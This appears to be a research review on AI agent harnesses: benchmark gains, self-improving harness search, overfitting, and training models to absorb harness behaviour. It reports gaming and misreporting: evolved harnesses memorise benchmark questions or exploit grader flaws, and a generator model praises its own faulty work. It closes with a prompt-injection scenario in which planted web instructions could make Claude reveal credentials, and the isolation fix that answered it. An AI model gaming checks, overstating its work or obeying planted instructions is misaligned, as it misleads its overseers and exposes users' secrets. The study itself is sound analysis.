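*Prime Agent*, by Karten, Zhang and Thomas, reported an even higher score on ARC-AGI-3 in August 2026, 95.5% with Claude Opus 5. Their harness gives the model a single tool, a Python session that stays open, so the model can store its history in variables and search it with code. The agent can also edit its own prompts, skills, memory and helper agents while it plays. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes earlier tests of this self-editing method on two Pokémon games. The agent started without handmade tools and got through the early and middle stages about as efficiently as an agent in a handmade harness. According to a guide on Agentpedia, the 95.5% was the best single run on the public games, but a median run scored 95.24%, so the high score wasn't due to one lucky run.

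This score isn't directly comparable with the 30.2% listed in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so not all of the 65-point difference can be credited to the harness. The 30.2% is the official result from the foundation that runs the benchmark, and it comes from private games. ARC Prize deliberately made the public games easier. The older Opus 4.8, for example, scored 1.5% officially and 4.9% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. NVIDIA makes the same kind of comparison when it presents its AVO system as a rise from 30% to 100% with the same model.

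The official harness is also very plain. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted long histories. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.) The score tripled because these changes removed a handicap, which a developer can do only once.

A fairer comparison tests one model on the same games, starting from a reasonable baseline harness. On the public games, Sol scores 38.3% in a baseline harness and between 99.9% and 100% in harnesses designed with human guidance. Better design therefore adds about 60 points, one of the largest harness gains on record for a frontier model.

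It is less clear how much of the gain would carry over to unfamiliar games, because developers had access to the public ones. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness developed mostly on one public game and says that only the private games can show how well it generalizes. The public games may also have been in the models' training data. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) raises this possibility for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released after the games came out.

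### Can models build such harnesses themselves?

People have built nearly perfect harnesses for these games, which makes the games a good test of whether an AI can do the same unaided. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) gave seven models little more than the rules, a way to connect to the games, and instructions to score well without wasting money. They tested two of the models at two levels of reasoning effort, and each of the nine resulting configurations built three separate harnesses. After playing five practice games, the model read the records and revised its harness, then repeated the process once. They ran all three versions of each of the 27 harnesses on all 25 public games, for 2,025 evaluations. Results on the 20 games not used for practice never influenced a revision.

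The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the practice games, from 26.1, but by only 2.8 points on the held-out games, from 24.5. About a third of the apparent improvement carried over, and the 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4, which includes zero. Fifteen harnesses improved and twelve got worse. With 27 harnesses, the study could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more, so it doesn't show that the revisions were useless.

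Extra spending does not explain the gain, because the average cost of a game fell from $10.30 to $7.57. But some models saved money and performed worse. In one case, Sol replaced a chain of connected responses with separate calls and short notes. Its cost fell from $31 to $7 per game, and its score fell from 44.0 to 22.0. Sol had probably discarded the kind of continuity that OpenAI found valuable.

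The models could have kept the earlier version whenever a revision looked doubtful, but they never did. Each of the 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated the result of always keeping the version with the highest practice score. This rule would have gone back to the original harness in nine of the 27 cases and raised the held-out gain to 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7. They thought of the rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. But it uses only information the models already had, which suggests that they lost part of the gain by misjudging when to stop.

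The self-built harnesses also scored far below the best available. With Opus 5 at its higher effort setting, they averaged 40.0 on the held-out games, while Tycho, a harness developed with human guidance, reached 100 on every public game. Opus's own harnesses relied mostly on prewritten code and called the model only 14 to 18 times per game, whereas Tycho's totals imply between 600 and 1,060 calls. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of human guidance, since Tycho's developers also used all the public games to choose their final design. GPT-6 Astra's self-built harnesses were an exception, scoring between 92.6 and 97.6 after revision. But Astra may need little from its harness. Lehmann and Vahdati cite an official leaderboard score of 99.9 for Astra in a simple harness that preserves its reasoning.

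The model always made its revisions in the same coding harness, so the system making the improvements never changed. These results therefore measure how well models improve a harness over two rounds, but can't show whether the gains would compound.

### When held-out tasks are not enough

Giving the improver more information can make overfitting worse. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) evolved harnesses for answering questions about videos and compared their scores on the tasks used for selection and on held-out tasks. The gap averaged 2.0 points when the improver could not see the questions, 2.9 when it read transcripts of the agent's attempts, and 3.2 when it received richer feedback that included images. Handwritten harnesses showed no gap. The share of a harness's advantage during selection that carried over to new questions fell from 0.54 with the least information to 0.30 with the most. Improvers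 that saw the questions also copied phrases from them into their code more often than chance would predict. The detailed records that help an improver such as Meta-Harness's therefore also give it more material to memorize.

In 115 of 162 runs in *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final harness scored lower on the test tasks than the best score seen during the search. Some drop is to be expected even without memorization, because the highest score in a search is partly luck.

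Shortcuts that work on a whole benchmark are more troubling, because held-out tasks usually come from the same source as the practice tasks and share their quirks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides a gain into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder that generalizes. In one case, overfitting accounted for 89% of the gain on average, although held-out scores had also risen. The evolved harnesses contained ready-made methods that matched how the benchmark's creators had built the questions, and in extreme cases the harnesses no longer called the model. A stronger AI had written these methods, so the scores reflected that AI's knowledge of the benchmark more than any improvement in the agent.

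*Bad Genius* (2026) proposes running an evolved harness on altered versions of the same tasks, where shortcuts that depend on the original versions would stop working. More generally, search can raise a score by exploiting flaws in the grader without improving the work.

### Searches with stricter rules

If the trouble comes from accepting too many edits, a stricter search should lose less of its gain on new tasks. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with *RRSI*, a system developed mainly at Google. Their improver can combine several edits in one proposal early in the search but fewer later, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. A second AI reads each proposal and rejects any that mention particular tasks or answers. Before the search, the team runs the original harness repeatedly to measure how much its score varies by chance. The search then rejects any new version that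 scores below the best so far by more than that amount, and marks for deletion any parts that have stopped helping.

A rise in cost also has to earn its place. If an edit raises the score by Δ*S*, beyond what chance would explain, and increases token use by a fraction Δ*C*, the system accepts it only if

Δ*C* ≤ β₀ + β₁Δ*S*

For example, if β₀ were 10% and β₁ were 5% per point, a four-point gain could justify at most 30% more tokens.

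The largest gain was with Gemini 3.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the score rose 14.1 points, from 64.6% to 78.7%. But those tasks had guided the search, and Wang and colleagues distrust scores measured that way. The same harness gained 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.8 on SWE-bench. SWE-bench left less room for improvement, but that doesn't account for the whole difference, because the new harness eliminated 40% of Gemini's failures on Terminal-Bench and only about 9% on SWE-bench.

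The results on office work are better evidence for the stricter rules. Xia and colleagues evolved a harness on legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark, then tested it on other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of other professional work.

| Harness | Legal tasks used in the search | Held-out legal tasks | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
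| Evolved without the rules | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Evolved with the rules | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The search scored higher on its own tasks when run without the rules, but the resulting harness gained almost nothing on other benchmarks. The harness evolved with the rules gained 3.5 to 4.7 points on those benchmarks. The two harnesses scored nearly the same on held-out legal tasks, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the difference.

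However, the harness from the stricter search used 55% more tokens than the original. Xia and colleagues compared it with other evolved harnesses but not with the original harness given extra attempts. They acknowledge that the added computation produced part of the gain. A test in which both harnesses used the same number of tokens would show how much of the four-point improvement remains.

Shah and Kathrotia's edited harness raised Gemini 3.8 Flash from 5% to 40% on 40 held-out bug-fixing tasks and used about 47,000 tokens per task, compared with 115,000 for the original. Three attempts with the original harness used 238,000 tokens and still solved only 5%, so the gain can't be a result of using more tokens. Half of the held-out tasks came from a software project that wasn't used in the search, and the edited harness solved 8 of 20 in each half.

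Shah and Kathrotia also let an AI rewrite the whole harness at once, with no validation tasks and no limit on tokens. The rewritten harness solved 17 of the 40 tasks, one more than the carefully tested one, but it raised the turn limit from 12 to 28 and used nearly ten times as many tokens. When they moved both harnesses to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, the rewritten harness solved 12 tasks and the carefully tested one solved 15. Neither difference means much with only 40 tasks, since the headline score of 40% has a 95% interval of about 26% to 55%.

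Shah and Kathrotia's weak starting harness explains much of the contrast with Wang and colleagues, whose agents could take up to 300 turns and solved about two-thirds of their tasks before any edits to the harness. An automatic search can find and fix faults that serious, and the fixes will help on new tasks and with other models. In harnesses without such faults, the gains on new tasks have mostly been between zero and five points.

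## Training later models to do what the harness did

A harness can improve the next model as well as the current one. It raises the share of attempts that succeed, and developers train a model on the successful attempts or reward it for succeeding. Absorption happens through this training, and the model then does on its own some of what the harness used to make it do.

### From a forced check to a habit

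In the example of the forced test run, an old model edits a file and tries to finish, but the harness makes it run the tests first. One fails, and the model corrects its edit, which gives the developer a record of a successful fix. A later model trained on thousands of such records might run the tests without being forced to, and the check would then have no effect.

Whether the model learns this depends on how the developer uses the record. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce its side of the record, given everything that came before. If the refusal stays in the record, the new model learns to run the tests after a refusal, which the old model already did. It may also learn to stop too early, because the record includes the premature "finish". To teach the model to run the tests without a refusal first, the developer has to cut the refusal and replace that "finish" with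 a command that runs the tests.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Suppose the model runs the tests unprompted in one attempt out of five, and succeeds in 70% of those attempts but 50% of the others. Rewarding success will make testing more common. But if the harness forces a test run every time, every attempt has the same 70% chance of success, and the reward no longer favors testing unprompted. A harness that reliably makes up for a weakness can therefore remove the training signal that would correct it.

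Developers have trained models before to do some of what the software around them did. In 2022, users got better answers by asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. OpenAI and DeepSeek later rewarded o1 and R1 for correct final answers, and these models reason at length without being asked. Tool use followed a similar path. *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) cites ReAct, a loop that prompts a model to use tools, and Toolformer, a model trained to call them. After such training, a reasoning model still has to generate the extra tokens, and a model that has learned when to use a calculator still needs access to one.

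The loop of search followed by learning comes from research on games. In expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber proposed in 2017, a slow search finds good moves, a neural network learns to pick those moves directly, and the improved network guides the next search. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go with a loop of this kind. What the network learned led to further gains, because a better network improved the next search. But a program can determine who won a game with certainty and almost no computation, which is true of few other tasks. AlphaZero also continued to play much better with search than without it, so training never made the search redundant.

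### What remains without the harness

To measure absorption, researchers need to test both the original model and the trained one, each with and without the harness. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used spreadsheets, AppWorld's simulated apps and a chemistry task. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) used the classification of criminal charges and chemical reactions. *Harness Annealing* (Yang, Chai and Wen, 2026) used questions about large code projects, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the table, "plain" means a minimal harness or none.

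| Task | Original model, plain | Original model, with harness | Trained model, plain | Trained model, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, apps and chemistry (average) | 23.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 | – |
| Criminal charges | 55.3 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Chemical reaction types | 30.1 | 79.0 | 90.8 | 83.6 |
| Questions about code | 59.9 | 66.8 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| Bug-fixing | 61.0 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 69.5 |

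In the first four rows, the trained model does better without the harness than the original model did with it. In bug-fixing, the trained model keeps only 3.4 of the 8.5 points gained when it goes back to the plain harness.

Training on a task usually helps by itself, so these scores alone don't show that the model learned anything from the harness. For chemical reactions, ordinary reinforcement learning with no harness reached 90.0, so the harness contributed almost nothing to the 90.8. For criminal charges, it reached 62.4, so about seven points probably came from the harness. Zhao and colleagues reported the best score each method reached during training, so all these figures are somewhat too high.

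Zhao and colleagues' harness had looked up similar past cases and shown them to the model. By the end of training, the model cited similar cases in at least 90% of sampled answers without being given any. It had learned to argue from precedent, but the cases it cited were now either recalled or made up. Zhao and colleagues accept that training can't replace live access to outside information.

In the experiment on code questions, the example runs came from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than the 9-billion-weight Qwen model being trained. The full harness added a progress record, a fixed order of work and a check of the draft answer to a basic set of tools. Yang and colleagues trained the Qwen model on runs from the full harness, then on runs from progressively weaker ones. With only the basic tools, the Qwen model did best after the second-to-last stage, scoring 77.0 and 77.7 on two benchmarks,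 and slipped to 76.3 and 77.1 after the last. A model trained only on GPT-5.5's tools-only runs, prepared in the same way, scored 72.5 and 77.5. The harness therefore added little on the second benchmark, where nearly all of the gain came from imitating GPT-5.5.

*Harness-Zero* has the best evidence that a model can learn from a harness. Ye and colleagues first had an AI evolve a harness for each kind of task. Then a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student, attempted the training tasks with only a command line, while GPT-5.6 Sol checked each step against the evolved harness's rules before it ran. Where necessary, Sol did the kind of rewriting that the forced-test example called for, replacing the step with the smallest correction that the student could have made itself. The student then trained on the corrected runs, which contained no trace of the review.

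The chemistry task, which asks for the ingredients of a given molecule, shows how much depended on the harness's rules. The untrained student solved 12% of the test tasks.

| Source of the training runs | Student's score afterwards, without the harness |
|---|---|
| Sol working alone | 12% |
| Sol working in the evolved harness | 3% |
| Student working in the evolved harness | 12% |
| Student, corrected by Sol without the harness's rules | 11% |
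| Student, corrected by Sol with access to the answers | 15% |
| Student, corrected by Sol with the harness's rules | 30% |

Sol's own skill can't explain the jump to 30%, since its corrections didn't help without the rules. Training the student simply to imitate Sol's runs in the harness also failed. The student kept calling tools that no longer existed.

Ye and colleagues also checked 28 behaviors that the student had shown only inside the harness. After training, the student showed each behavior in an average of 82% of the relevant tasks. It reopened a saved spreadsheet to check it in all 17 relevant tasks, but fetched every page of a long list in only 21 of 53. It outscored the original model with its harness on spreadsheets and apps, but not on chemistry, where it scored 30% and the original model with its harness scored 38%. The chemistry harness also supplied code for validating molecules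 and knowledge about reactions. Ye and colleagues conclude that models absorb procedures more easily than deep domain knowledge.

The average of 44.3 comes from three separately trained specialist models. A single model trained for all three jobs averaged 35.8 and kept about two-thirds of the harness's gain.

### When training deepens the dependence

Training inside a harness can also leave a model less able to work without it. The 9-billion-weight model scored 59.9 with tools alone before training. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on complete runs from the full harness, without rewriting them, it scored 16.5 with tools alone and 62.2 with the harness. The same kind of fine-tuning on tools-only runs also cut the tools-only score, to 32.5, so dependence on the harness doesn't explain the whole drop.

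The bug-fixing experiment gives a cleaner example. Wei and colleagues' method, Self-HPO, alternates between improving the harness and training a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. In each of two rounds, the current model proposed six edited harnesses, and the system kept the best. The model then went through 50 steps of reinforcement learning inside that harness, and the tasks it never solved during training guided the next search for edits.

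The final model and harness together scored 69.5%, compared with 67.5% for the same amount of training in the plain harness and 65.2% for harness edits alone. But in the plain harness, the Self-HPO model scored only 64.4%, three points less than the model trained there. The evolved harness added 3.5 points to the original model's score and 5.1 to the Self-HPO model's. If the Self-HPO model had fully absorbed what the harness did, the harness would have added nothing to its score.

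The forced-test example suggests a reason. In a variant of the experiment where Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the edits, the harness warned the model when time was running out, sent back empty patches, and substituted a working patch when the model's was malformed. Training with these safeguards puts little pressure on a model to learn to work without them. Ye and colleagues cite another study of coding agents in which training across several harnesses did not improve results in an unfamiliar, minimal harness.

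Alternating between training the harness and training the model can make both worse. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write harnesses and another to do household tasks in a text-based simulation, switching between the two in long phases. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%. The task model's success rate without any learned harness fell from 82.5% to 48.0% between the second and third phases, so much of the damage was in its weights.

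One harness in that run had a trivial bug. It looked for the model's last action in the wrong place, so it failed to register that the model had cleaned a sponge and kept prompting it to clean the sponge. The later model finished this task in 14 turns without the harness but ran out of turns with it. Wu and colleagues suspect that following such guidance during training also taught the model bad habits. When both models learned from the outcome of every attempt instead of alternating in long phases, the success rate reached 97.0%.

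### Whether absorption ends the gains or renews them

If a model learns to do everything useful that its harness did, the harness no longer helps. Zhao and colleagues' trained model did slightly worse with its harness than without it. On this view, a harness improvement provides early what the next model would do anyway, and it adds nothing once that model arrives.

But the gain remains in the weights, and Ye and colleagues' trained model needed 27% to 87% fewer input tokens per task than the original model with its harness. The next harness no longer needs instructions and checks for the old failures, so it can address new ones. Yang and colleagues make this argument in their conclusion, and Ye and colleagues expect better models to build better harnesses, whose gains are then trained into the weights. The same loop motivated Lee and colleagues' search for better agent plans, although they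 worked only on the harness. If each round of training made the next round of harness improvements larger, training those gains into the model would let them compound without the ceiling of a frozen model.

In *HarnessX* (2026), the Darwin Agent Team tested whether training gets past that ceiling. With a frozen 9-billion-weight Qwen model, harness evolution peaked at 37.4% on GAIA and 49.0% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. When the team also trained the model on the attempts from the search, the peaks rose to 41.7% and 54.0%. The training compares attempts at the same task across successive versions of the harness. If two attempts in an older version fail and two in a newer one succeed, training makes the model more likely to repeat its choices from the successes and less likely to repeat those from the failures.

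However, each attempt keeps the prompts and tools of the harness that produced it, so the model is trained to work within those harnesses. The comparison doesn't include the trained model without its harness, so it doesn't show how much of the harness's work the model learned to do itself. The gains were about four or five tasks on each benchmark, and the team measured them on the same tasks it used for the search and the training.

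*HELIX* covers only the step from harness to training data. Fan and Huang ran 65 harnesses, assembled from the parts of four open-source agents, on 100 programming tasks. The best harness solved 52 tasks, against 50 for the baseline, but the 65 together solved 79. Extra attempts explain much of that gain, since the baseline solved 72 in ten tries. The more useful product is pairs of runs on the same task. In one pair, both patches passed the new tests for a bug, but one broke two older tests, which makes that patch a good example of what to avoid. Fan and Huang prepared 438 training records from 200 runs. They did not train a model on them, so *HELIX* offers no evidence on how much of the gain a trained model would keep without the harness.

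Self-HPO is the best available test of whether training renews the gains from harness search, because it ran the full cycle of search and training twice. On SWE-bench Verified, the first harness search added 3.3 points and the first round of training added 3.5. The second search added 0.8 points and the second round of training added 0.9. The first cycle removed 17% of the failures present when it began, and the second removed 5%.

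Training did not clearly make the second search more productive either. When Wei and colleagues continued the search without training the model, it added 0.9 points, about the same as the 0.8 after training. On a benchmark covering other programming languages, the second search helped the trained model and slightly hurt the untrained one. Differences this small are within the variation between runs, and two cycles are too few to establish a trend. But the loop stopped after two cycles because the set of tasks the model never solved had stabilized, and renewed gains would require the harness to keep turning failures into successes.

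The final agent's pass@8 was 84.8%, up from 80.0% for the original, so it could solve some tasks that the original could not. On tasks that the original had failed eight times out of eight, the final agent succeeded in 6.1% of attempts, though the original would also have solved a few of these with more tries. It did 2.2 points worse on tasks the original had always solved. These figures are all for the trained model inside its evolved harness, so they don't show that the model alone can do more.

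A better test would separate the harness from the model after every cycle. Suppose a model solves 40 tasks in a plain harness and 50 in an evolved one, and after training it solves 50 in the plain harness. Researchers would then discard the evolved harness and spend the same budget evolving a new one around the trained model. If the new harness adds only one or two tasks, little gain is left once the model has absorbed the first harness. If it adds another ten, the gains are continuing at the same rate. If it adds more than ten, and the next cycle adds even more, the gains are compounding. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) describes part of this procedure for a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. The method clears the agent's learned skills after training and evolves new ones around the updated model.

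The test also needs a second model, trained for just as long in the plain harness, to show how much of the progress comes from training alone. Fan and Huang would also track whether the ranking of harnesses changes after training and whether the agent fails in different ways.

Compounding also requires a better improver, so the earlier test of improvers should be repeated with the trained and the original model. Some evidence suggests that the improver matters here. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.8's harness edits raised the frozen Qwen model to 69.1%, compared with 65.2% for Qwen's own edits. By contrast, Lin and colleagues found that stronger models proposed no better edits than weaker ones. In *JoMoHa*, success reached 97.0% when the harness-writing model trained along with the task model, and 90.5% when only the task model trained. If training on ordinary tasks also improved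 a model's harness edits, each round of training could lead to larger gains in the next, but the two Self-HPO cycles show no sign of this.

This route also needs computing power for training and access to the model's weights, which users of closed models don't have. Self-HPO ran on eight NVIDIA B200 processors. By its stated settings, its two rounds of training required at least 25,600 attempts at bug-fixing tasks, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. *HarnessX* avoids some of this computation by training on attempts already made during the harness search.

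## What happens to harnesses in everyday use, and the bitter lesson

Most people who use agents never train a model or run harness evolution; they just install updates. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* reports that Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Qwen Code each averaged 10 to 18 releases a week in the year to February 2026, while the code editor VS Code averaged fewer than one. If ordinary harness improvements add up, the same model should do better in a recent release of a harness than in an early one.

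### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

In the same study, researchers at Queen's University in Canada tested this on Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line coding agent. They ran 35 successive releases with one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which they hosted themselves so that nobody could change it. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with a ten-minute limit per attempt.

| Measure | Result | Rank correlation with release order |
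|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 23% to 39%, averaging 30.5% | 0.21 (p = 0.23) |
| Tokens per task | About 391,000 in the first nine releases, 668,000 in the latest | 0.74 (p < 0.0001) |

The solve rate shows no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases reached the 39% peak.

The two attempts at a task had the same outcome 88% of the time. At that level of consistency, a release's score could be off by about 5 points either way, and the scores of 35 equally good releases would still span about 10 points. The observed span of 16 points probably includes some real differences, but most jumps from one release to the next are weak evidence of a real change. The trend test also doesn't rule out a slow rise, since the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.5. The result is therefore good evidence against large, steady gains, but only weak evidence against small ones.

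The rise in token use is much clearer. The researchers say it nearly doubled, though their averages show a 71% increase. Later releases sent a starting prompt about 8% longer and took 18% more turns. Even allowing for each extra turn resending the whole conversation, these two changes would raise token use by only about 30% to 40%. Longer tool output may explain some of the rest. In one release, developers rewrote the search tools and changed how tool output was presented to the model. Tokens per task rose from 217,000 to 330,000, while the solve rate stayed at 26%. The project's automatic tests still passed because they check whether the software works, not how well the agent performs its tasks.

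The researchers also single out the provider layer and context management as the riskiest parts of the code. The provider layer formats requests to the model and interprets its replies. Releases that mostly added code to the provider layer tended to solve fewer tasks than the release before, and releases that mostly added to context management tended to use more tokens. Both findings are plausible, since this code determines what the model reads. But the study covers ten components, nine measures of change and three outcomes, which makes 270 possible correlations in each of two analyses. About 13 of the 270 would look significant by chance alone, and the tables list only five in one analysis and six in the other. The paper's accounts of individual releases also conflict in places. For example, it gives release 0.5.0 a solve rate of 27% in one passage and 32.5% in another.

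These results cover one product, one fairly small model and one kind of task. Many of the changes had other aims, such as translating the interface, and could not have helped fix bugs in Python projects. The developers may have tuned later releases for newer models. The ten-minute limit may also have disadvantaged releases that take more turns.

### The same work for fewer tokens

Developers can cut a harness's running costs a lot when they set out to. In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an AI to search for ways to reduce the token use of PI, a deliberately small open-source harness. Most of the team work at NVIDIA. The AI began with 152 ideas and tested selected ones in more than 3,000 runs across 535 practice environments. A change survived only if it saved tokens and kept task performance within preset limits. The search excluded the 51 public tasks of *EdgeBench*, although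 11 of them served as a final pass-or-fail check on finished candidates.

Four changes survived, and together they make up SoL-Pi:

- Action Fusion lets the model edit a file and run a follow-up command, such as a test, in a single call.
- Online Context Compact considers shortening the history whenever the agent finishes a step of its plan, and does so if the expected savings exceed the cost.
- Evidence-Preserving Reducer has a cheaper model extract the important lines from long test logs. Ordinary code checks that the quotations are exact, and the agent gets the full log if they aren't.
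- ObservationPack sends any tool output over 10 kilobytes in full twice, then replaces it with a short excerpt and a reference for retrieving the rest.

The team developed all four with GPT-5.6 Sol and then moved them unchanged to Claude Opus 5. The savings below are calculated from the paper's token counts.

| Harness | Tokens saved, Sol | Score, Sol | Tokens saved, Opus 5 | Score, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
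| PI | – | 44.8 | – | 44.8 |
| With Action Fusion | 12% | 46.7 | 11% | 50.5 |
| With Online Context Compact | 40% | 42.0 | 19% | 49.2 |
| With Evidence-Preserving Reducer | 10% | 44.6 | 19% | 43.4 |
| With ObservationPack | 6% | 47.2 | 39% | 47.0 |
| With all four (SoL-Pi) | 49% | 42.0 | 45% | 42.2 |

Liu and colleagues describe SoL-Pi's performance as comparable to PI's, and it keeps about 94% of PI's score with either model. SoL-Pi halved the number of tokens but cut the bill by only a third, because nearly all of the tokens are repeated text, which providers bill at a steep discount. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, SoL-Pi solved 15 and PI solved 18, and SoL-Pi's cost per solved task was 12% lower. SoL-Pi is therefore partly an improvement and partly a trade of slightly weaker performance for lower cost.

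The token savings from the four changes add up only partly, because they overlap. If the changes were independent, together they would have saved 56% of the tokens with Sol and 65% with Opus. With Opus, ObservationPack alone gave most of the total saving. Three of the four changes also raised Opus's score when added alone, but the combination scored lower than any of them. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so some of the differences may be noise.

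*HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), by another team, reports a more favorable result. On 32 development scenarios, SoL-Pi used 71% fewer tokens than PI and succeeded 33% of the time, against 21% for PI. It still cost 2.9 times as much as running the model with no harness, for five more successes. One of the team's own edits was meant to save tokens by loading tool descriptions only when the model needed them, but it raised token use by 11% and made the results worse.

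Some waste comes from ordinary faults in the harness. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran one model, Kimi K3, in five harnesses. Several of them started bug-fixing tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused import errors and repeated retries. A programmer can fix that once for every model. Other waste came from the model and recurred across harnesses. Kimi tended to write out from memory what it took to be the project's original fix, and then abandon it. No broad feature of the harnesses, including the number of tools, consistently predicted how much they wasted.

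Savings could in principle compound, because a search for harness improvements consists mostly of running agents. If each run costs a third less, the same budget pays for one and a half times as many runs in the next search. Liu and colleagues plan to start their next search from SoL-Pi for this reason. They call the idea "recursive efficient improvement" and write that they haven't demonstrated it. A second saving of similar size would have to come from a harness that no longer contains the most obvious waste, and one and a half times as many runs may not be enough to find it.

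### What the added code is for

Qwen Code's growth is typical. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and compares eight of them with versions from three months earlier. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million between April and July 2026, and Mistral's agent, Vibe, grew by 77%. The core of mini-SWE-agent, by contrast, is about 100 lines. Its developers report a score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, and the score reported for Codex is 69%. The mini-SWE-agent result shows that fixing bugs doesn't require a million lines of code, but the two agents used different models at different times, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller harness is better.

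Much of the additional code does work that doesn't raise benchmark scores. It isolates commands from the rest of the computer, asks the user for permission, displays progress, recovers from crashes, connects to other software and lets companies restrict what the agent may do. Barbaste and colleagues hypothesize that success rises steeply with the first few parts of a harness and then levels off, while further work improves safety and convenience, but they ran no benchmarks to test this.

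The evidence on whether simpler harnesses do as well as complex ones is mixed. In the SoL-Pi experiments, PI outscored the far larger Codex by 44.8 to 34.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and roughly tied with Claude Code on Opus 5. METR found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than simpler loops. But Hu and colleagues built a harness with more parts than mini-SWE-agent, including extra tools and helper agents, and it scored 6 to 7 points higher with two strong models. The prompts grew by only 7% to 16%, so the gain probably didn't come from reading more text. A hundred-line harness may still have a lot to gain from added complexity.

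Useful ideas also spread quickly. One agent in the April sample kept rarely used tools out of the prompt until the model searched for them, and three did by July. Codex's developers copied the names of Claude Code's hooks (points where users can insert their own checks), and another agent's developers credit four competitors in their code comments. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) traces the commit histories of three harnesses built on very different philosophies and also finds them converging. So a good idea helps every developer, but each gains from adopting it only once.

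### What developers removed and what they kept

Developers who maintain a harness through several generations of models can see which parts stop being useful. Their accounts usually lack a controlled comparison, and they come from companies with something to sell. Anthropic, for example, sells both models and a hosted service for running agents, so it benefits if customers believe either that new models make old workarounds unnecessary or that a good harness is still worth paying for.

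The Anthropic engineer who built the video-game harness of planner, generator and evaluator later tried to simplify it. The first attempt removed many parts at once and performed worse, and the engineer couldn't tell which missing parts were responsible. Removing one part at a time worked better. Some parts may have become unnecessary because Opus 4.6 had by then replaced Opus 4.5, and others may never have been needed.

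| Part of the harness | Why it was there | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start with handover notes | Sonnet 4.5 finished early as its context filled | Removed with Opus 4.5 |
| Building one feature at a time | Earlier models lost track of large jobs | Removed with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | The generator praised its own faulty work | Kept, but reduced to checks after a full build |
| Planner | Without it, the generator built too little | Kept |

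Without the one-feature rule, Opus 4.6 then worked coherently for over two hours on a music program. The evaluator still found that the record button did nothing and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. According to the engineer, the evaluator was a waste of money on tasks the model could already do reliably, but useful on tasks slightly beyond that. As models improve, the evaluator becomes redundant on some tasks and useful on harder ones. The engineer concludes that better models change which harness designs are useful, but don't reduce the range of useful designs.

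Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to ask what their harness can stop doing. Its main example is deciding what the model reads. Many harnesses put every tool result into the prompt. When Opus 4.6 could instead write code to filter results first, its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Anthropic presents this as removing a decision from the harness, but it is also a harness improvement, since it required a new tool and raised a frozen model's score by 16 points.

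The same post describes compaction, a feature that condenses a model's history so it can keep working, and that became more valuable as models improved. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp no matter how much compaction it was allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Part of that rise comes from stronger models, but Sonnet's flat scores suggest that it couldn't make use of the extra compaction. Compaction let the later models turn more computation into better answers because they were better at choosing what to remember.

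Security controls have also lasted. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which promotes the company's hosted service, describes an early design that ran Claude's code in the same container as login credentials. An attacker who planted instructions in a web page or file only had to get Claude to reveal them. The engineers moved the credentials out of Claude's reach. Issuing credentials with narrower permissions would have relied on a guess about what Claude couldn't do with them, and that guess would get worse as Claude improved, so in this case a stronger model increased the need for the harness.

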